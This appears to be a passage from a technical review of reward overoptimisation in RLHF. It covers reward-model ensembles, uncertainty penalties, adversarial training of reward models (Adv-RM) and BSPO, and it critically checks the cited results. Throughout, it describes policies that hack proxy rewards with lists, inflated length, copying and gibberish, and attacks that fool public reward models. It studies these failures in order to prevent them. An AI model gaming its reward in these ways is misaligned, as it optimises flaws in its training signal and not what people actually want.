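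It is also unclear whether the agent completed its task. On the smallest grid, its reported true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by spending all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. Yet its reported observed return was 9.1, about what it would earn by walking directly to the goal. On the largest grid, its mean reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for DQN, a standard method that visited the traps constantly. Avoiding traps should lower the mean reward, but any episode that reaches the goal within the 80-step limit earns at least 2 points, so the agent must have failed to reach the goal in some episodes.

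The trap counts are inconsistent too. For the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, one table lists 10 trap visits for the new method and another lists 274. Both tables show a reduction above 90%, but the discrepancy makes the exact percentage hard to trust.

Singha also added random noise to the annotators' labels. As the noise rose from zero to 30%, average safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the baselines and only from 0.3 to 0.4 for the new method. This is evidence that the method is robust to independent errors, which make annotators disagree, but not evidence that it is robust to a bias they share.

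The results for two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, are harder to interpret. On Walker2d, the new method earned about 110 points, while other methods peaked near 350. Singha counts the lower score as a success because a reference policy, trained with a penalty on jerky joint movements, averaged 108.3. But high rewards on this task are not necessarily a sign of hacking, because MOPO earned 1,916 points on a version of the same robot, and Yu and colleagues treated that as good performance. Without a direct measure of how the robots walked, the lower score could mean either less hacking or less learning.

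### The cost of caution

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava.

Caution can also lead to inaction. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline. If the reference is the starting state, staying there scores zero under every possible reward, so the robot moves only if some route scores above zero under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing routes with typical behaviour in the design setting, but they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. In Singha's experiments, raising λ above 10 made the agent reluctant to explore and lowered its final returns.

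Lu and colleagues found that larger penalties usually improved performance when they also let the policy practise for longer stretches in the simulator. The form of the penalty also matters. MOReL, a method developed at the same time as MOPO, ends a simulated run when uncertainty crosses a threshold, whereas MOPO's gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar territory if the reward is worth it.

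*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies that range from optimistic to pessimistic instead of using a fixed penalty. This postpones the choice of how cautious to be, but still requires a way to choose among the policies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer to be essential. In the shortcut example, a robot that learned the unknown square's value before choosing would score −0.9, −0.4 or 9.6, averaging about 2.8. The cautious detour always scores −0.9, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the robot's score by less than about 3.7 points. This assumes the designer is available and answers correctly.

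## Penalties for disagreement among reward models

MOPO lowers the reward where a learned simulator is likely to be wrong. Developers can apply the same idea to the reward model in RLHF. They train several reward models on the same human comparisons and lower the reward for responses that the models score differently.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of k reward models into a single reward:

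- **Mean:** the average of the k scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores.
- **Variance-penalised:** the average minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their average.

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5. The first response is an ordinary answer. The other two are hacks, one of which fools three of the models and the other all five:

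| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Hack that fools three models | 5, 5, 5, −1, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | −1.72 |
| Hack that fools all five | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

The ordinary answer has a variance of 0.02 and loses 0.01 points, while the first hack has a variance of 8.64 and loses 4.32. Training would favour this hack over the ordinary answer under the mean, but not under the other two rules. Any penalty weight λ above about 0.07 puts the ordinary answer ahead. The second hack beats the ordinary answer under all three rules. The two have the same variance, so no value of λ can change their order.

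The worst-case rule has no weight to set, but the reward depends entirely on the model that gives the lowest score. Coste and colleagues note that this caution can reduce performance. The drawback of the variance penalty is that it penalises unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. With λ at 0.5, if four models give an answer 2 and the fifth gives it 7, the mean is 3, the variance is 4 and the penalised score is 1. If the fifth model had also given it 2, the penalised score would have been 2. At this λ, raising one model's score lowers the penalised score once that model's score is more than 1 point above the mean. An unusually good answer that only one model scores highly can therefore receive a lower reward than a mediocre answer.

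These rules also require the models' scores to be on the same scale. Human comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a model could add 6 points to the score of every response to a prompt and still predict the same preferences. If the models add different amounts, the lowest score comes from the model that adds the least. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small term to the reward models' training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

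### Tests with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' test, in which a large gold reward model supplies the true reward. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the main results are for the 44-million size. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts, with two responses per prompt. They differed only in data order and in the random starting values of the final layer, which produces the score.

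In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to make the data more realistic, since human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules improved the final gold score compared with the average single reward model. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with the reversed ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

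The results were weaker for reinforcement learning with PPO. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This small penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a KL weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and this lowered the final gold score considerably.

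The variance among the five reward models during PPO helps to explain the difference between the rules. When the policy maximised the mean reward, the variance rose to nearly three times its initial level with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones, because the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20%.

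Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. The benefit remained with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, which were almost as large as the policy, and with different amounts of training data.

These 2023 results come from models far smaller than current ones, and the way the experimenters added noise probably favours ensembles. As in Singha's tests, random errors create disagreement that a penalty can detect, whereas a bias shared by all the reward models, such as a preference for longer answers, may not create any.

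### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on three tasks, using data without artificial noise. In the first, a model summarised Reddit posts, and in the second it wrote the next reply of a helpful assistant. Both tasks used human comparisons. In the third, a model summarised news articles, and the reward came from a classifier that predicted whether the article supported the summary.

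One study examined whether it matters how the members of an ensemble differ. Reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they share whatever it has learned. The researchers therefore pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial parameters and which part of the text they saw. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

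The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest summarisation models, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% if they came from the same one.

Models from the same pretraining run also share many of their errors. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its choices received an average score of 2.88 from the model itself, 2.63 from models from the same run, and 2.35 from models from other runs. If we treat the scores from other runs as less biased, the model overrated its choices by 0.53 points, and comparing it only with models from its own run reveals less than half of that error.

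The researchers then compared a single reward model with ensembles of five. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy, using the largest proxies and the mean rule:

| Reward used to select responses | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
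| Ensemble, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Conservative rules were not clearly better than the mean. For summaries selected with the largest ensemble from different runs, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the worst case. With the smallest models, the worst case and the mean minus one standard deviation did slightly better than the mean. The median also gives little protection once a hack fools a majority of the models. For the hack above that fools three of five models, the median is 5.

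Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and ensembles didn't always prevent overoptimisation. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant replies, for policies trained with the smallest reward models and the mean rule:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
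| Ensemble, same pretraining run | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining runs | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three scores fell when the KL weight dropped from 0.05 to 0.025. The fall was much smaller for the ensemble from different runs, which also reached the highest score. Larger reward models reduced the problem, and the score was still rising at a KL weight of 0.01 with the 3-billion-parameter ensembles. However, the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

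Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' output that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human comparisons.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries of news articles became much shorter.
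- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The annotators' comparisons help explain some of these changes, because they slightly favored longer summaries and more copying. Training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. A short, vague summary of a news article is unlikely to contradict the article, so every model rewarded such summaries. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and it hardly mattered whether their members came from different pretraining runs.

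The researchers trained these policies with the mean of five reward models from different pretraining runs, and with each model alone. Length and copying increased with every model, so a variance penalty would probably have done little to stop them. The case of lists is less clear, because only three of the five models pushed the share of lists to about half when used alone. This resembles the hack that works on three models, so a worst-case or variance-penalised rule might have limited lists better than the mean did.

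Ensembles can miss errors that all their reward models share, because disagreement measures uncertainty only where the training data leaves room for different conclusions. Earlier research on neural networks found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. If every reward model has learned that longer summaries are slightly better, they can all apply that rule to absurdly long ones without disagreeing.

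Pretraining several language models to make their errors more varied is also expensive. A developer who has spent a large budget on one model is unlikely to train four more just to build an ensemble of reward models.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three scoring rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They represent uncertainty about a response's reward with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can give equal probability to each model's score.

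The derivation imagines an adversary who replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between Q and p, so large changes are expensive. The response's reward is then the lowest total the adversary can reach:

reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

This has an exact solution:

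reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β) under p)

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This mirrors the best policy under a KL penalty, which shifts probability towards responses with high rewards.

With β = 1, the exact formula gives the hack that fools three models a score of −0.09. The adversary puts 99.6% of the probability on the two models that scored it −1. A larger β penalizes changes to the distribution more heavily, so the formula approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero.

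The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula as a series:

reward = mean − variance/(2β) + further terms

The further terms depend on the distribution's shape, such as how lopsided it is, and are zero if it is normal. The remaining terms give the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β), so the weight of 0.5 in the example corresponds to β = 1.

The five scores of this hack are far from normally distributed, so the approximation can be poor:

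| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Variance-penalised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.16 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.09 | −1.72 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.91 | −40.6 |

The two agree when β is large. When β is small, the variance rule gives a score far below −1, the lowest score any of the five models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores could justify that score. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the further terms. Even the variance estimate from five models is typically off by about 71% of the true value, and reducing that error to 10% would take about 200 models.

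In the simplest version, β is also the weight of the KL penalty in training, so developers don't have to choose λ separately. But this can make the penalty very large. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula sets λ to 50, but they reported good results with λ values like 0.1 and 0.5. At λ = 50, even the ordinary answer in the example would lose a full point, and a 71% error in its variance would change its score by about 0.7 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two values of β serve different purposes and need not be equal. If they differ, developers must again choose how cautious to be.

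The formula also requires the distribution p to be calibrated to the reward models' real errors. If the spread of the scores is only a third of the typical error, the variance is nine times too small, and λ would have to be nine times the value the formula gives. Tuning λ by experiment may compensate for this unnoticed, but the fixed value of 1/(2β) cannot. When all five models share an error, p is narrow and centred on the wrong value, so the hack that fools all five scores between 4.8 and 5.0 whatever β is.

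Standard reward-model training makes good calibration harder because it records only which response won a comparison, so a preference that 51% of people share gets the same label as one that 99% share. Hahami and colleagues suggest collecting degrees of confidence and training with a loss that preserves them, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Singha similarly criticizes earlier methods, which may model disagreement among annotators while learning the reward but discard it when training the policy.

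The case for pessimism depends on the fact that training pushes the policy towards the reward model's errors, not on uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula, with the signs reversed, from a Bayesian argument that ignores this risk of exploitation. It raises the reward of uncertain responses, and with β = 1 it gives the hack that fools three models a reward of about 4.5. The main text doesn't report any experiments, so the case for setting λ to 1/(2β) is theoretical for now.

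### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models takes about five times as much memory and computation as one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several designs that need less, such as sharing everything except the models' final layers, or averaging the parameters of several models to make one. Averaging the parameters leaves only a single score, so a disagreement penalty can't be computed.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built their ensemble of reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction called an adapter. The correction to a large matrix is the product of two thin matrices. If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 32 wide, the correction has 1.6% as many parameters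 as the original.

The number of parameters trained in an ensemble of five adapters was just 1.25% of the total in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.53% of the total in a model with about 350 million. But the adapters make only small changes to the same model, so their scores tend to be too similar. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a term to the reward models' training that encourages the adapters' matrices to point in different directions.

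| Reward model based on Llama 2 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One fully trained model | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| Five adapters | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Five adapters trained to differ | 72.0% | 0.485 |

The accuracy gains are useful, but the calibration results are less encouraging. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its preferences and how often it is right, and even the best result is almost 50 percentage points. The calibration error also tests the ensemble's average score, so it doesn't show whether the adapters disagree more when they are wrong.

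In a second, more direct test of the disagreement, disagreement among ordinary adapters rose quickly as the policy drifted from its starting point, and then could no longer distinguish good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. Disagreement among the adapters trained to differ rose gradually throughout.

Zhai and colleagues then trained policies to write summaries, using a larger gold model to measure the true reward. The policy clearly overoptimised when its reward was the mean of the adapters' scores. Subtracting a penalty based on the scores' standard deviation stopped the overoptimisation and improved the final gold score. The penalty is measured relative to the average disagreement so far, so a response with less disagreement than usual gets a small bonus. They warn that the penalty can be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

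### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, e, and then calculates the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers assume that the numbers are a good description of the response and that the weights are the unreliable part, because the model learned them from limited comparisons. They estimate the uncertainty of a score as

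uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M summarises the descriptions of all the responses in the training comparisons, and b sets the overall scale. Suppose each description has only two numbers, and M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number was usually large in training and the second usually small. A response described by (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one described by (0, 1) has b. The estimate is high when a response relies on features that were rare in the training data.

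One option is to subtract this amount from every response's reward. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead finds the single set of plausible weights that makes the policy's responses look worst on average, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose (0, 1) describes half of the policy's responses and (0, −1) describes the other half. Separate penalties would subtract b from each response's reward. But any error in the second weight that raises one half's scores lowers the other half's by the same amount, so AdvPO subtracts nothing on average. Taking the worst case separately worked better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments on inverse reward design.

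AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to reference responses, such as answers that annotators preferred. If these responses are reasonably good, the comparison keeps the worst-case objective from discouraging all improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models. GPT-4 and human annotators judged the responses, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

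| AdvPO compared with | Assistant replies: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Ensemble of three models, with penalty | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| LoRA ensemble, with penalty | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses account for a good part of its advantage on summaries. When PPO also used them, its share of losses fell from 75% to 55%. The comparison with the ensemble of three is also imperfect, because each member had only 3 billion parameters so that their total size would match that of AdvPO's single reward model. The test is good evidence that one large reward model can work better than several small ones of the same total size, but it didn't compare AdvPO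 with an ensemble of equally large models.

The uncertainty estimate also relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks and assumes that the reward model represents responses well. If the model represents a confident falsehood almost the same way as a correct answer, the estimate will be low for both.

### Training reward models on their own mistakes

A penalty for disagreement leaves the reward models' errors in place. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement to find and correct them. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training for reward models in 2016 but did not implement it.

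The method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the responses that the target rates above the starting policy's average and that cause unusually strong disagreement.
3. Pair each of them with an ordinary response that the target also scores above average, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
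4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train the reward model again from scratch.

After two rounds, the researchers' own attack no longer worked.

To test the first step on its own, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading public reward models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the target model scored the adversarial response higher than the alternative but a judge preferred the alternative. Human judges confirmed 100% of the sampled attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% on its 340-billion-parameter one. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to responses without punctuation.

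Automatic judges were less reliable. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. The researchers suggest that adversarial responses may fool these judges too.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement indicates low quality. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, where penalizing it would mostly add noise. Disagreement therefore seems useful for detecting extreme failures but nearly useless for ranking normal answers. This may be partly why conservative rules did no better than the mean in many of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. In *A Unifying Lens*, Hahami and colleagues cite another use of uncertainty, sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

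In reinforcement learning with human comparison data, policies trained against the improved reward models kept beating the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. In a test with a gold reward model, Adv-RM did at least as well as two ensemble baselines, one using the mean and the other subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. The main benefit was a smaller decline in performance after the peak, since the best gold score improved only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training.

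The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, because each round trains another policy and another reward model. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

Adv-RM can find a hack only if the second reward model gives it a low score. Adv-RM would probably miss the long summaries and replies formatted as lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for the same reason the ensembles did. A second reward model trained on different data or built from a different pretrained model should catch more of these hacks, but both models can still learn a preference that is common across the human comparisons.

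## Penalties for responses unlike the reward model's training data

Adv-RM expands a reward model's training data with responses that the model scores wrongly. Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and penalise responses unlike those in its training data, because its scores are least reliable on such responses. A KL penalty instead measures distance from the starting model.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model learned from comparisons of English answers, many of them long and divided by headings. The starting model writes short, plain answers, and it replies in Welsh to questions in Welsh:

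| Response | From the starting model | In the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plain English answer | Common | Common |
| Long English answer with headings | Rare | Common |
| Welsh answer | Common | Absent |
| Gibberish | Rare | Absent |

A KL penalty discourages departures from the starting model's behaviour. It therefore discourages a shift towards long answers with headings, even if the reward model's training data contains many of them, but does little about Welsh answers that the starting model already gives, even if the data contains none. A penalty based on the reward model's data would discourage the Welsh answers and allow the long ones. The two penalties differ little if developers collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but they can differ a lot if developers reuse a dataset built from other models' responses.

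### Testing each token

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a method that checks every token (a word or part of a word) the policy writes.

Most reward models start as language models. Developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. BSPO keeps both layers. It trains the model to score responses and to predict each next token of the responses in the comparison data, giving the second task much less weight. The model can then estimate how likely a response from that data would be to continue with any given token. The second task adds almost no memory or computation and hardly changes the accuracy of the scores.

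In the theory, a token is unsupported if this probability is zero. A network's estimate is rarely exactly zero, so the experiments used a threshold of 0.0001. A single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported, because every later token continues a text unlike the data.

To find out whether the test identifies responses that the reward model misjudges, the researchers paired each response from ordinary training runs with the starting model's response to the same prompt. They then checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same response. In one run, the two models agreed on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The gap was smaller in the other two runs (71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%).

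Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so a larger share of them came from policies that had learned to exploit the reward model.

### A floor under the value

PPO trains a separate network to estimate the value of a partial response, which is the expected reward once the response is finished. Training makes a token more likely if it leads to a higher value than the policy's average at that point. BSPO trains the value network to output a fixed low number, −15 in the main experiments, after any unsupported token.

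Suppose the policy chooses a familiar token 98% of the time, leading to an expected reward of 3. It chooses an unfamiliar token 2% of the time, and the reward model overrates the result at 8:

| | Average value | Familiar token, relative to average | Unfamiliar token, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.10 | −0.10 | +4.90 |
| With the floor | 2.64 | +0.36 | −17.64 |

Ordinary training shifts the policy towards the unfamiliar token, and the floor reverses this. Once the policy stops choosing that token, the average is 3. The floor doesn't change the values of familiar tokens, whereas a penalty for disagreement among reward models can also lower the reward of a familiar response.

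The researchers prove that an idealised version of BSPO keeps improving until it finds the best policy that uses only supported tokens. The argument has three steps:

1. Every unsupported token has the floor value, and no supported token has a lower one, so the improved policy chooses only supported tokens.
2. For such a policy, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training.
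3. Choosing the highest-valued token therefore raises the expected reward in each round, until no supported alternative is better.

"Best" here means the highest proxy reward. The theorem guarantees nothing about the true reward unless the reward model is right about supported responses.

The floor needs little tuning as long as it is no higher than the lowest value a response could really have. In a test where the lowest reward was −10, floors from −10 to −25 gave similar results. The probability threshold matters more. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but training improved more slowly at 0.001, perhaps because this excluded too many ordinary tokens. Training also improved more slowly at 0.0000001, perhaps because this let unfamiliar tokens through.

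### BSPO against KL penalties and ensembles

The main experiments started with Alpaca-7B and used a gold model with 8 billion parameters. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. The researchers compared BSPO with five alternatives: PPO alone, PPO with a KL penalty, Moskovitz and colleagues' capped reward, and ensembles of four reward models combined by either the worst-case or the variance-penalised rule.

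With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score rose along with its proxy score and ended higher than that of any other method, most of which overoptimised. The researchers also tried several weights for the KL penalty. The penalty kept the gold score rising only while the policy stayed fairly close to the starting model, whereas BSPO continued to improve at larger KL divergences. This supports the idea that the two distances differ, and that a KL penalty rules out useful responses the reward model can judge. However, BSPO's published algorithm also includes a KL term, so the floor may not account for all of the improvement.

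The ensembles were a weaker baseline than they could have been, because their members all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed.

A further test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. The policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and GPT-4o compared their responses with those of the starting model:

| Training | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
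|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO was still improving at the end. This test didn't compare it with a KL penalty. BSPO also did best when the researchers reversed 15% of the training labels and when they used a smaller dataset of 20,000 comparisons. PPO and the worst-case ensemble overoptimised earlier on the smaller dataset.

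BSPO's responses also stayed moderate in length without a specific length penalty, while those from PPO and the variance-penalised ensemble drifted towards the maximum length that the experiment allowed. This result is encouraging because ensembles had failed to control length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. BSPO may have limited length because text that continues long after a typical answer would have ended contains tokens that are improbable under the data.

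### The caution method for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling doesn't train a policy or estimate values, so it needs a different kind of penalty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted one from research on exploration. Some reinforcement learning agents receive a bonus for visiting situations where a neural network makes poor predictions, since poor predictions are a sign of novelty. The caution method turns this bonus into a penalty:

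1. Take the numbers that an intermediate layer of the reward model computes for a response.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce these numbers for typical responses.
3. Measure the predictor's squared error on each of the n candidate responses.
4. Subtract λ times the error from the candidate's reward, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

The typical responses in step 2 come from the language model, and Yu and colleagues use them as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore measures distance from the starting model's usual output, as represented inside the reward model. If the predictor's training included questions in Welsh, Welsh answers would look typical even if the reward model's training comparisons contained none.

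### What the caution theorem proves

The theorem describes a response as a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward depends on only a few familiar directions in the space of these numbers. The proxy scores those directions correctly but also rewards movement in unfamiliar directions that don't affect the true reward, so best-of-n selects partly for irrelevant features. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the proxy's score vary equally, best-of-n achieves on average 1/√2, or about 71%, of the true reward from always choosing the best of the n candidates.

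The predictor starts with random weights, and training on examples that vary only in familiar directions leaves its weights for other directions unchanged. Its error therefore grows as a response moves further in an unfamiliar direction, and so does the penalty. With a suitable λ, caution earns less reward than a perfect choice would, but the gap stays below a fixed limit. The reward from a perfect choice grows roughly with √(log n), so the share of it that caution earns approaches 100% as n grows.

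This result is weaker than it may seem. In the same model, ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving as n grows, only more slowly, so the theorem doesn't cover the fall in true reward that the method is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes that the predictor's training examples don't vary in unfamiliar directions, but in the experiments those examples came from the same language model as the candidates. A suitable λ depends on the size of the proxy's error, which a designer doesn't know.

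### Results on mathematics and reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The other two tests were MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a broad set of reasoning tasks. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

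| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination clearly reduced the decline at large n. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% appears to compare caution's best result with the reward model's result at n = 512. When both methods are measured at n = 512, they differ by 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%.

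On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model was unreliable on these harder problems. Format also seems to matter a great deal. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should score well above 1.7%. The responses that the reward model scored highest probably often lacked an answer that the scoring program could read.

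One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The reward model ranked a wordy, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The solution also left out the required marker before the final answer, and caution moved it down to 996th. A predictor trained on correctly formatted responses can detect a missing marker even if it can't detect the error in the reasoning.

For GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's share of the combined score. Accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a share of 0.2, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. A designer can therefore set the share somewhat imprecisely, but too small a penalty achieves little.

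### Unfamiliar responses that are better

Yu and colleagues object to methods that treat all unfamiliar responses alike. They mainly criticise an earlier form of best-of-n with a chi-squared penalty, which limits how far the distribution of selected responses can move from the original one. They consider it too conservative because it penalises unfamiliar responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Some of these responses are better than any typical response, and finding them is the reason for sampling many.

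The objection also applies to BSPO, which gives every unsupported token the same minimum value. An excellent answer that uses a rare technical term could fall below the threshold and score no higher than gibberish.

Caution is more flexible because its penalty is gradual. Suppose a typical answer has a reward of 1.2 and no penalty, while a slightly unusual one has a reward of 2.0 and an error of 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the unusual answer scores 1.6 and still ranks above the typical one. If its error were 1.5, it would score 0.8 and rank below, however good it was. Caution only partly answers the objection, because the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is and doesn't directly measure its quality.

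### Pessimism's Paradox

In experiments reported in *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that policies exploited the reward model more when they started closer to its training data. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used three values of β, the weight that keeps the policy near its starting point. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

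| β | Distance from reward data | Reward model disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | – | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

This is weak evidence from three settings and one task. Sahoo and colleagues support their conclusion with a rank correlation of 1.0 between β and damage, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. They report a p-value below 0.05, which an exact test on three points can't produce.

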